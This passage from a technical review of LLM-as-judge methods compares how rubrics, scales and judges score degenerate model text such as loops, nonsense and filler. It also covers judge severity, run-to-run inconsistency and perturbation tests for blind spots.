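The most obvious alternative is to give each failure its own scale. Park, Yang and Jung (2025) came close to this in *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation*. Their decoding method pushes a model away from stories it has already written for the same prompt, which can damage the text if the push is too strong. OpenAI's o4-mini judged each story on four scales from 0 (intact) to 1 (broken), covering grammar, the development of ideas, word choice, and "noise" such as loops and rambling. Each scale contributes a quarter of the total.

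But the judge returns only the total, a label and up to four written issues. The label changes from "OK" to "DEGENERATED" at 0.30. For the looping tax answer, the noise score should be 1, while grammar and word choice should be 0. If the judge also gives 0 for the development of ideas, because the first sentence is clear, the total is 0.25 and the label is "OK". A score of 0.2 for development would raise the total to 0.30. The written issues may reveal the loop, but they are harder to count than four separate scores would be.

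Averaging the total over many stories also makes it ambiguous. Park and colleagues treat an average above 0.1 as a serious loss of quality. An average of 0.1 could mean that one story in ten is completely broken and the rest are perfect, or that every story scores 0.4 on one scale and 0 on the others. Printing the four scores would distinguish these cases and would add only a few tokens per story.

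Human ratings partly support this judge. Seven people rated how well the stories held together, from 1 to 5. They gave a low score of 2.24 to a version of the method that the judge also often marked down. But they scored plain random sampling lowest, at 1.53, while the judge's average degeneration score for it never exceeded 0.03 on any model or set of prompts. The people read only the last five of the fifteen stories in each set, so the two results do not cover quite the same text, but a gap this large still needs an explanation.

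A yes/no flag is simpler. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system in which one model invents tasks and another learns to answer them. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the training data by choosing the better of two answers and separately marking each one as degenerate or not. Because the judge must always pick a winner, its preference alone would not show when both answers are degenerate. The flags record this in the same call. Kaplan's seven-point rubric has a similar flag for "derailed" responses.

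The J-Zero prompt lists what counts as degenerate: loops, an echo of the question, a nearly empty answer, leaked instructions or role labels, and an answer that breaks off mid-sentence. It also tells the judge not to count a particular truncation marker against the model, because the marker comes from the researchers' display. This avoids one of the problems with length limits. But a flag doesn't identify which of these failures occurred, and the list doesn't include nonsense or off-topic text.

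Chu and colleagues used the judge to check whether the preferred answer in each training pair was better, and they report win rates rather than flag counts. For one type of pair, the preferred answer won 87.9% of comparisons at first and about 66% later. They attribute the decline to harder tasks, which is plausible, but flag counts could have shown whether more answers were also degenerating.

Some failures can be measured without a judge's score. *CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes unhelpful passages from correct mathematical reasoning and trains a model to prefer the edited version. The paper measures repetition by counting repeated word sequences and finding the longest repeated span, and needless continuation as the percentage of tokens that come after the final answer. It uses LLM judges only for illegible or irrelevant material, averaging the results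 from several commercial models.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model's reasoning more repetitive than before training, but reduced the amount of text after the answer. An overall quality score might have shown little change, whereas the separate measures showed both effects. With CLORE added, both problems decreased.

A percentage is also easier to interpret than a score of 3. In the looping tax answer, the first sentence has 16 words and the repeats have another 16, so 50% of the text comes after the answer. A judge could estimate the percentage of illegible text in the same way, and a person could check the estimate by marking the affected passages. The boundaries are difficult to find because advice about basil, unlike a maths solution, may not have a recognisable final answer. The CLORE analysis also combines illegible and irrelevant material, so the nonsense and the recipe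 would still share a number. Averaging several judges' ratings reduces the effect of one judge's habits, but it doesn't remove mistakes the judges share.

Researchers can instead name the types of failure. This was necessary in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which describes attempts to disable parts of a model so that its text resembles aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury or disease. People with aphasia may produce broken sentences, or fluent speech that makes little sense. Both would get a poor score on a general degeneration scale, as would any ordinary machine failure, so the score would not distinguish them.

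The study therefore trained a classifier with five categories: healthy speech, three groups of aphasia, and "model scrambles". The last category covers loops, stray brackets and formulaic repetition that human experts did not recognise as aphasic. This keeps natural disfluency separate from machine artifacts. A judge's prompt could make a similar distinction with a simpler rule, such as not penalising hesitations and false starts when the task is to imitate speech.

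The categories helped explain why an experiment failed. One search method missed its target in 19 of 42 settings, and 12 of those failures were model scrambles. A researcher could tell from this that the method usually failed by breaking the model too badly, rather than by producing the wrong kind of aphasia.

This design also had the most thorough check. People validated the examples of scrambled model output that an LLM judge had helped select. The classifier was right on 83.3% of held-out transcripts, and human experts agreed with its labels on 90% of the damaged models' answers. But it required a large collection of clinical transcripts and 259 examples of scrambled output, and its training texts only told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A different project would need its own categories and examples.

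The simplest option is a single label, "coherent" or "gibberish". It gives a figure anyone can understand, such as "12% of responses were gibberish", and a person can check a sample quickly. It also discards the most detail. A slightly confused answer and a hopeless one may get the same label, and the soup recipe would be labelled "coherent".

Here is how the five designs would probably treat the three tax answers:

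| Design | Loop | Nonsense | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four scales, one total (Park and colleagues) | 0.25 or higher, so possibly "OK" | Degenerated | OK, because the judge never sees the task |
| Preference and flag (Chu and colleagues) | Flagged | Unclear | No flag, but should lose to any relevant answer |
| A measure for each problem (Wu and colleagues) | High repetition, 50% after the answer | Illegible or irrelevant | Illegible or irrelevant |
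| Named categories (*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*) | Model scramble | Possibly aphasia | Possibly healthy speech |
| Coherent or gibberish | Depends on the judge | Gibberish | Coherent |

None of them cleanly separates looping, nonsense and filler. A practical combination would use a word count to catch exact loops and ask a judge that can see the request two questions, whether the text makes sense and whether it addresses what the user asked. Loops that repeat an idea in new words would need a third question.

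### When one number is enough

A single score requires fewer calls to the judge. If a researcher tests ten steering strengths with 1,000 responses each, one rating per response takes 10,000 calls. Three independent queries per response, as Wu and Aji used, take 30,000. Asking for all the scores in one call keeps the total at 10,000, but makes it easier for one rating to influence the next.

Even with separate scores, someone choosing one steering strength must still decide whether to accept a few more loops in exchange for a few fewer irrelevant answers. But the researcher chooses the weights openly and can change them later without running the judge again. For a quick ranking of twenty models, this benefit may not justify the extra work. In the experiment by Murugadoss and colleagues, a full rubric made only a small difference to GPT-4 Turbo, which also suggests that a general rating can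 be adequate for ordinary text.

The weights matter least when the damage is severe. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest scores in it. The looping tax answer has scores of 0, 9 and 9, so its overall score could be anywhere from 0 to 9. A response of only "and and and" might get 0 for repetition, 0 for meaning and 1 for relevance, which would put its overall score between 0 and 1 whatever the weights. If a researcher only wants to know when a model collapses completely, one number should be enough.

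A compromise is to give every response one score and ask for the type of failure only when the score is low. If 800 of the 10,000 responses score below 4, this takes 10,800 calls instead of 30,000. It works only if every failure of interest gets a low first score. If the first prompt asks only about coherence, the judge might give the onion soup response an 8 and never reach the question about relevance.

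## Do scores mean the same thing across scales, runs and judges?

Du and Tanaka-Ishii had two judges rate continuations of the Heidegger article with the same prompt. For progress in information, DeepSeek-R1-14B gave the text from ordinary decoding an average of 7.21 out of 10, which the rubric describes as "good forward motion". GPT-5 mini gave it 2.51, in the band for "major failure modes".

| Quality | DeepSeek, ordinary decoding | DeepSeek, with the remedy | GPT-5 mini, ordinary decoding | GPT-5 mini, with the remedy |
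|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.26 | 8.27 | 6.32 | 6.25 |
| Syntax and style | 6.98 | 7.07 | 6.10 | 6.07 |
| Progress | 7.21 | 7.14 | 2.51 | 2.22 |

The two judges rate the quality of the text differently, but neither judge's scores differ clearly between ordinary decoding and the remedy for looping. Du and Tanaka-Ishii compared the full distributions of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and got p-values between 0.22 and 0.98, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of a difference. A harsh judge can still be used to compare two methods if it is equally harsh to both.

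A finding of no difference is weak evidence by itself, because a judge that gave every text 2.5 would find none either. The 4,000-token continuations are a better test. With ordinary decoding, texts generated at temperature 1.0 scored lower than those at 1.2 on all three qualities, according to both judges. But on progress the gap was 1.66 points for DeepSeek and only 0.73 for GPT-5 mini, so the judges agreed on the direction of the difference and not on its size. (Only 6% of the continuations at temperature 1.0 were eligible for scoring, so those averages may rest on very few texts.)

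The others were ineligible because they had collapsed. Du and Tanaka-Ishii detect collapse from the model's next-token probabilities, which keep returning to nearly the same values when a text is stuck. Among the 1,000-token continuations, 84% passed this test with ordinary decoding and 99% with the remedy. At 4,000 tokens and temperature 1.0, the figures were 6% and 99%. Excluding the collapsed texts was reasonable because the aim was to check whether the remedy harmed healthy text. But the two methods look about equally good from the judges' averages alone, even though ordinary decoding collapses far more often.

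### How far apart are judges?

A gap of almost five points out of ten is large, but big differences in severity between judges are common. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human grades on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. All 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores constant differences, so a researcher who chose a judge by its correlation would not learn how harsh it was.

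Human raters can differ less in severity than LLM judges do. On a second collection of essays, in English, two trained human raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the spread among the judges was 15% to 33%. But human agreement depends on the task. In *BenGER* (2026), which tests legal reasoning, human reviewers' scores for the same solution typically spanned about 24 points.

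Updating a judge can also change how severely it scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered Sunkavalli's scores for the same essays by 133 points. A researcher who scored an unmodified model last year and a steered model this year could therefore mistake the effect of a judge update for damage caused by steering. Rescoring the old responses with the new judge would avoid this.

Even when a single judge scores all the models being compared, another judge may rank them differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment with two judges whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.60. It argues that its main comparison, between models trained on insecure and on secure code, is robust even though the absolute scores vary. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that rankings changed with the judge. It also cites work by Brocai and Becker, who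 found that judges disagree mostly about texts of similar quality. If this holds for degenerate text, changing the judge should rarely reverse a comparison between a collapsed model and a healthy one, but it could easily reorder two lightly damaged models.

### Asking the same judge again

A judge's ratings of the same text can also vary between runs. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate the same news summaries repeatedly. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.587 across GPT-4's repeated ratings, lower than the 0.659 among human experts. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, but it gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3%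 of cases.

Much of this variation comes from the temperature setting. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 and gave 94% of responses the same score in all three runs. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had one judge rate 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five ratings was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average ratings still ranked the responses about equally well at every temperature. That was a fairly easy test, because the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user.

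Averaging over many responses doesn't always remove enough of this variation. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini rated 200 responses per task ten times. The averages were precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. A researcher choosing between steering strengths of 1.0 and 1.1 could face the same problem.

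Repeated ratings cannot correct a judge's severity. If GPT-5 mini gives a passage 2 for progress where most readers would give it 7, ten more runs will only give a more precise estimate of the model's own low score. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures self-consistency separately from agreement with people.

### Is 0 to 5 the best scale?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters treat a 4 out of 5 as equivalent to an 80 out of 100. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. The students waited at least about a week before rating the same material on a different scale.

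Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Unlike ordinary correlation, the version they used requires raters to give similar numbers, and a similar ranking isn't enough. For *n* items and *k* raters, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{I - E}{I + (k-1)E + k(R - E)/n}$$

where *I* measures the variation between items, *R* the variation between the raters' averages, and *E* the disagreement left over. Suppose people give three responses 2, 5 and 8, and a judge gives them 4, 7 and 10. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1. But *I* is 18, *R* is 6 and *E* is 0, so the ICC is 18 / (18 + 4), or 0.82. The judge loses marks for scoring everything two points too high.

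To compare people with models, Li and colleagues treated the average human score and the average model score as two raters:

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
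| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement overall and on four of the six tasks, but 0–100 did better for sentence similarity and 0–10 for open-ended answers. With only 25 items per task, some of these differences could be chance. The task affected agreement much more than the scale did. None of the tasks involved degenerate text, and the two that seem closest to judging it, rating summaries and open-ended answers, had some of the lowest agreement.

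The combined figures also understate how much the models disagreed on some tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the six models' average had an ICC of 0.944 across all tasks, but only 0.632 on open-ended answers and 0.573 on summaries. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion", because the tasks with clear answers dominate the total. A test set for degenerate text could create the same illusion if it contained only perfect answers and pages of "and and and". Nearly any judge could tell those apart, so a high ICC would be little evidence of how well it scores partly damaged text.

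Stureborg and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the best scale. When GPT-4 rated summaries in whole numbers, its average rank correlation with experts was 0.339 on a scale of 1–5, 0.428 on 1–10 and 0.383 on 1–100. Two differences in method help reconcile the results. Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores such as 3.7, whereas five whole numbers force a judge to give many texts the same score. Stureborg and colleagues also measured only the ranking, so scores that were consistently too high did not lower the correlation.

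*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges generally distinguished the quality of chatbot replies more reliably on a five-point scale than on a three-point one, but seven points brought no consistent further gain. For degenerate text, a 0–5 scale with fractions or a 0–10 scale is a sensible default. There is little reason to expect a judge to distinguish 101 levels on a 0–100 scale.

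### Favoured numbers

Judges use long scales unevenly. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a scale of 1–100. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than 92, there were smaller peaks at other round numbers, and the models hardly ever used the range from 1 to 60. The rated summaries were mostly readable, which may explain the lack of low scores but not the clustering at round numbers.

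Newer judges have similar habits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini rate the same answers on 13 different scales, including some that nobody would normally choose, and then tried further ranges. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave exactly 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the same set of answers a 5 in 78.9% of cases. Researchers usually convert scores to a common range with

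$$\text{rescaled score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

which turns the 5 into 100 but the 7.0 into 80. The judge apparently chose 7.0 because it is a round number near the top, and the conversion made the answers look 20 points worse.

Ordinary scales cause less trouble. When Kim and colleagues replaced 0–5 with 0–100, the rescaled score changed by more than 10 points for 5% to 9.2% of answers on five of their six main benchmarks. On the sixth, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, it changed that much for 24.2%. Some of these changes would probably also occur if the judge used the same scale twice. Kim and colleagues also compared 0–5 with a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, and the results varied widely by judge. The rescaled score changed by more than 10 points in 5.3% of cases with Qwen3.7-Plus and in 99.1% with Llama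 3.1 8B.

Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer often helped. On a set of maths problems, this instruction reduced the share of large changes on the 6.2–7.2 scale from 64.8% to 3.2%. It helped less on a set of difficult open-ended requests, where the share fell from 97.1% to 71.6%. A rubric for degenerate text could do the same for the bottom of the scale by stating exactly what should get a 0.

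When a judge favours certain numbers, a small change in the cutoff can also make the reported failure rate jump, even though the responses are the same. If a judge gives many responses exactly 70, changing the definition of failure from "below 70" to "70 or below" counts all of them as failures too.

### Why an average can mislead

Looping tends to be all or nothing, because a model that enters a loop often stays there. A damaged model may therefore write many normal responses and a few unusable ones. Nonsense and filler can vary more by degree, but strong steering can also turn whole responses into nonsense or filler.

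Suppose a model scores 9 on half its responses and 1 on the other half. Its average is 5, the same as that of a model that scores 5 every time. A third model might score 1 on a quarter of its responses, 5 on half and 9 on the rest, and it also averages 5:

| Model | Average | Share below 3 | Share below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half perfect, half broken | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Always mediocre | 5 | 0% | 100% |
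| Mixed | 5 | 25% | 75% |

The first model may be usable if a program can detect and regenerate its broken responses. Regenerating wouldn't help the second, because every new attempt would be just as mediocre.

The share of responses scoring below 3 identifies the broken ones here, but a single cutoff can also be misleading. At a cutoff of 6, the always-mediocre model looks worst, although it never breaks down. A bar chart with one bar for each score shows the full distribution without requiring a cutoff. If there isn't space for a chart, the shares below two or three cutoffs give most of the same information.

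Averages also change little when rare failures become more common. If a model's good responses score 9 and its broken ones score 1, a rise in the broken share from 2% to 10% lowers the average only from 8.84 to 8.20. One user in ten now gets a useless answer instead of one in fifty, but a reader who sees only the average might think that all responses got slightly worse.

However, a cutoff has to suit the judge. With a cutoff of 3 for progress, GPT-5 mini would probably fail much of the healthy text that Du and Tanaka-Ishii collected, while DeepSeek would pass nearly all of it. Sunkavalli reports that at a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays passed by the human grade but failed by the score from Amazon's Nova Lite.

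A distribution with two peaks can also come from the judge rather than the text. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half points. In one set of 15 scores, it used only 3.5 and 7.5. Its average over a larger set of 150 was 5.03, although it rarely gave a score near that. Another judge spread its scores from 4 to 10 on the same kind of essays, so the essays probably did not split so sharply in quality.

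A researcher who found two peaks in coherence scores could check them with a second judge. If that judge gave many of the same responses intermediate scores, the first judge's tendency to avoid such scores would be a likely explanation for the peaks. Reading a dozen responses from each peak would be a simpler check.

### Running out of scale

A ceiling effect occurs when so many responses get the top score that the scale can't show which are better. Suppose light steering makes a model's prose slightly repetitive. If the judge gives both the original and the steered responses a 5 out of 5, the researcher will see no damage. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 78.9% of answers got a 5, which left little room for such distinctions, even if many of those answers deserved the score.

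Longer scales don't necessarily solve this. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs of responses in which one was known to be preferred. On a 1–10 scale, the judges often scored the preferred responses above 8 and the rejected ones only slightly lower.

Telling the judge to give excellent answers the maximum score may worsen the ceiling effect. On the maths problems, this instruction raised agreement between scales, but the judge then gave the maximum to 95.4% of the answers. Scores clustered at the maximum are useful for checking whether a model has collapsed, but not for finding the first signs of damage.

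A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Once a response is nothing but "and and and" and scores 0, further damage cannot lower the score. A researcher who increases the steering strength beyond that point will see a flat line and might wrongly conclude that the damage has stopped getting worse.

A harsh judge can also score healthy text so close to the bottom of the scale that a collapse barely changes the average. Du and Tanaka-Ishii's results illustrate this if we assume that every collapsed text would have scored 0 for progress. With DeepSeek as the judge, the average including these texts would be 0.84 × 7.21 = 6.06 for ordinary decoding and 0.99 × 7.14 = 7.07 for the remedy, an advantage of about one point. With GPT-5 mini, the averages would be 0.84 × 2.51 = 2.11 and 0.99 × 2.22 = 2.20, so the remedy's advantage would be only 0.09 points even though it prevents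 just as many collapses.

A judge's severity cancels out of a comparison when it lowers every text's score by the same amount, but this fails when some scores reach 0 and can't go any lower. Before using a judge to measure collapse, a researcher should check that it scores intact responses well above the bottom of the scale.

### A point is not always the same size

Averaging scores also treats every one-point step on the scale as the same change in quality. But a judge might raise a score from 1 to 2 when a stream of random words becomes a barely readable paragraph, and from 7 to 8 when one awkward transition is removed.

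Choi and colleagues describe scores in a way that allows for unequal steps. In their model, each response has an underlying quality *θ*, and each score *k* has a threshold *β*<sub>k</sub>. The probability that a judge gives at least *k* is

$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

where *α* determines how sharply the judge responds to differences in quality. When *θ* equals *β*<sub>k</sub>, the probability is one half. If the thresholds for 2 and 3 are at −3 and −1, a score of 2 covers roughly two units of quality. If those for 8 and 9 are at 1.0 and 1.2, a score of 8 covers only 0.2.

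Human answers also show uneven thresholds. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) includes a four-point questionnaire about mobile devices with thresholds at −2.25, −0.72 and 2.97, so the third answer covered more than twice as wide a range as the second. The respondents weren't grading text, but a judge's scores are no more guaranteed to be evenly spaced.

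The size of a step can vary between judges as well. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one Gemini judge's scores were 0.59 levels too low in the lowest quality band and 1.09 too low in the highest. Sunkavalli found a similar narrowing of the scale on two sets of English essays but the opposite on a third. Adding a fixed number of points would not correct such a judge, because the error varies with the quality of the text.

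Unequal steps between scores can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose model A's two responses score 2 and 8, and model B's score 4 and 5. Model A has the higher average, 5.0 to 4.5. But if the steps near the bottom are larger, scores of 2, 4, 5 and 8 might correspond to 10, 50, 60 and 80 on an evenly spaced scale of quality. Model B would then be ahead, 55 to 45. The share of responses scoring below 3 doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is 50% for model A and 0% for model B on either scale.

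## Which kinds of degenerate text do judges miss?

A judge can use its scale sensibly and still miss flaws in a text. Researchers look for these blind spots with perturbation tests, in which they damage a text in a known way and check whether its score falls. Nobody has to rate the texts first, because the damaged version should be worse by design. KC (2026) calls this "gold-labelling by degradation" in *BabelJudge*.

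Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, measure the result as the average drop in score:

$$\Delta S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(S(x_n) - S(x'_n)\bigr)$$

Here *x*<sub>n</sub> is an original text, *x'*<sub>n</sub> is its damaged version and *S* is the judge's score. If three answers score 8, 7 and 9 before the damage and 5, 7 and 6 after it, the drops are 3, 0 and 3, so the average drop, Δ*S*, is 2. The average doesn't show that the second answer's score stayed the same, so some studies count the unchanged scores instead.

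Researchers can test a judge by damaging a text and checking whether its score drops, but only if the edits make the text worse. Shuffling five separate tips for growing basil, for example, may do no harm, and then the judge is right to leave the score unchanged. Researchers also need some harmless edits for comparison, because a judge could pass the test by marking down every edited text.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, include both kinds of edit in a set of tests developed at the US research organisation RAND. A judge should change its verdict when they rewrite a response to violate the rubric, but not when they paraphrase it or add blank lines. Their trial was small, usually with ten texts per test. On two of the three benchmarks where they tried these edits, the four judges were least consistent when only the layout changed. A damaged model that adds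 stray spaces to its text might therefore lose marks for the spaces rather than for what it wrote.

### Repetition

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of repetition in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that every point in the list appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

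This is an example of verbosity bias, a judge's preference for longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, but they failed when an answer repeated itself in different words. Word counts also miss this kind of repetition.

In a more recent test, KC added sentences repeated word for word to the end of a good answer and had a judge choose between the two versions. The judge, a small, compressed Qwen2.5 model, made 40 comparisons in each of four languages, based on ten answers per language. It chose the padded version 3 times in English, 7 times each in Arabic and Swahili, and 10 times in Hindi.

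These results look better than those from 2023, but the test was easier to pass. A tie counts as a success, so the judge did not have to notice the repetition. The damage was also mild if the formula KC prints is complete, because each answer then gained only one repeated sentence, even at the higher of the two severity levels. The test also includes shuffled sentences, but KC reports accuracy only for all five kinds of damage together (81.5% in English and 66.0% in Swahili), so we can't tell whether the judge noticed the shuffling.

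Both of these experiments asked the judge to choose between two texts. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, instead tested a system that scores students' short answers about difficult social situations from 1 to 5. Models from the GPT-5 series pick out relevant features of each answer, and a regression trained on human ratings turns these into a score. In most work on degenerate text, the score comes straight from the judge. When Walsh and Ivan appended a second copy of each answer, the average score of 545 answers fell from 3.11 to 2.82.

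Walsh and Ivan report this change as an effect size, Cohen's *d*, of −0.24. An effect size compares a change with the normal variation in the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean after} - \text{mean before}}{s}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, here about 1.15. Dividing −0.29 by 1.15 gives −0.25, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

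A small *d* can be misleading because *d* depends on which texts the researchers chose. Walsh and Ivan picked answers from every part of the scale, which made *s* large. If they had used only good answers with a standard deviation of 0.4, the same drop of 0.29 points would have given a *d* of about −0.7. Some of their answers also had starting scores so close to 1 that the scores could hardly fall.

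Still, an average penalty of 0.29 points is light for a text whose second half copies the first. An answer that started at 4 and lost that much would score about 3.7 and pass most coherence thresholds. The score did at least fall. Walsh and Ivan cite an older automatic scoring system that raised its scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale when someone duplicated the text.

One extra copy is also far from the loops that damaged models produce, which may run to dozens of copies and should be easier to spot. Zheng and colleagues give an example of repetition that a model produced on its own. A user asked LLaMA-13B, an early model without chat training, for three ways in which a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. Its first example was increasing the money supply. The second added lowering the discount rate, and the third repeated both and then listed increasing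 the money supply again. GPT-4 called the answer repetitive and preferred the alternative. But GPT-4 could compare it with a good answer to the same question, and a judge that scores one response at a time can't.

### Filler

For filler, the choice of judge matters a great deal. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Five judges then compared the short and long versions. The verbosity score is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the long version minus the share in which it preferred the short one, so 0 means no overall preference:

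| Judge | Verbosity score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Llama and the two Gemini judges rewarded filler. The evidence that the other two penalised it is weak. With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that the short version won only six more times than the long one. Claude could have preferred the short version 6 times and rated the other 44 pairs as ties, or preferred the short version 28 times and the long one 22 times.

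Preferring longer answers is often reasonable, because they may contain more information. Soumik therefore also cut 25 thorough answers down to about 40% of their length. All five judges usually preferred the complete version, with accuracy between 88% and 100%. The Llama and Gemini judges can evidently recognise a more complete answer, but they also seem to treat extra words as extra content. However, the filler in Soumik's study was fluent and on topic, and judges might be less tolerant of off-topic filler.

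Walsh and Ivan added three kinds of filler to their students' answers as well as the duplicate copy:

| Text added to each answer | Average length in words | Average score | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill that the question tests | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A retelling of the situation in the question | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
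| A stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgmental approach | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The retelling made the answers 77% longer but barely changed the average score. The stock sentence raised it slightly. Walsh and Ivan point out that this sentence has some meaning, but students can memorise it and add it to any answer. It also mentions qualities that the system rewards. Filler that uses the rubric's language may therefore be harder for a judge to ignore than filler about something else.

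Judges find it easier to recognise a response that is entirely off-task. When Walsh and Ivan matched answers with the wrong questions, scores dropped heavily. Older judges sometimes failed even on such responses. In an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges trivia questions with reference answers and replaced every response with "Yes", "Sure" or a copy of the question. The judges mostly rejected the copied question, but some, notably Llama 2 70B, marked many of the "Yes" and "Sure" responses as correct.

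Thakur and colleagues suspect, but did not confirm, that a judge faced with an unrelated response may assess the reference answer instead, which is correct. If they are right, prompts like the one for ShopX, which supplies a reference answer but not the user's request, should be used with caution.

### When an unchanged score is a success

The retelling moved the average from 3.11 to 3.12. This was a good result for Walsh and Ivan, who wanted to measure skills such as teamwork, so padding should neither raise nor lower a student's score. For a researcher who wants to measure off-task filler, the same result is a failure because the score should have fallen.

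Published tests differ on whether padding should change a judge's score. Dev and colleagues lengthen a response while keeping its content, and count any change in the score as an error. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, add vague or irrelevant material and count an unchanged score as an error. A judge that strictly penalised padding would tend to do badly on the first test and well on the second, so being "robust to verbosity" is not a reason to choose a judge for detecting filler.

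Tests that only require filler not to raise the score are also very easy to pass. A judge that gave every text a 7 would pass all of them, so a pass is informative only if the same judge lowers its score for some other kind of damage.

The amount of filler probably matters more than its presence. Five irrelevant paragraphs should lower the score far more than one polite opening sentence, which should have little or no effect. A researcher could add one, three and five paragraphs about the history of basil to the same answer and check that the score falls further each time. The rubric would have to state roughly how much filler is acceptable, because otherwise the penalty has no defined starting point.

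### Nonsense

Doddapaneni and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests on incoherent text. GPT-4 Turbo answered a range of requests and then damaged its answers according to specific instructions, and graduate students checked the results. The same model then scored the original and damaged versions separately. Among the damaged long-form answers, 91 had coherence errors and 90 were vaguer, less relevant or missing context. The test also included 516 harmless edits, such as paraphrases.

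| What the judge received or had to do | Incoherent answers penalised (of 91) | Vague or irrelevant answers penalised (of 90) | Harmless edits with an unchanged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a score only | 78 | 9 | 83% |
| Explain, then score | 82 | 30 | 71% |
| Use a rubric | 47 | 2 | 96% |
| Assess one named quality | 58 | 1 | 96% |
| Assess one named quality with a rubric | 45 | 0 | 97% |

The judge missed 13 of the 91 incoherent answers with the simplest prompt and 44 with a rubric. This may be partly because the rubric allowed only three scores, so a flaw had to be serious to move an answer from 3 to 2. But the judge improved only slightly when Doddapaneni and colleagues extended the scale to five points.

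The judge caught more errors when asked for an explanation first, but it also changed its score for 29% of the harmless edits (last column), so some of that apparent sensitivity may be instability. The rubrics made the judge steadier but less responsive to real damage. The prompt that performed best on harmless edits was one of the worst for finding incoherence.

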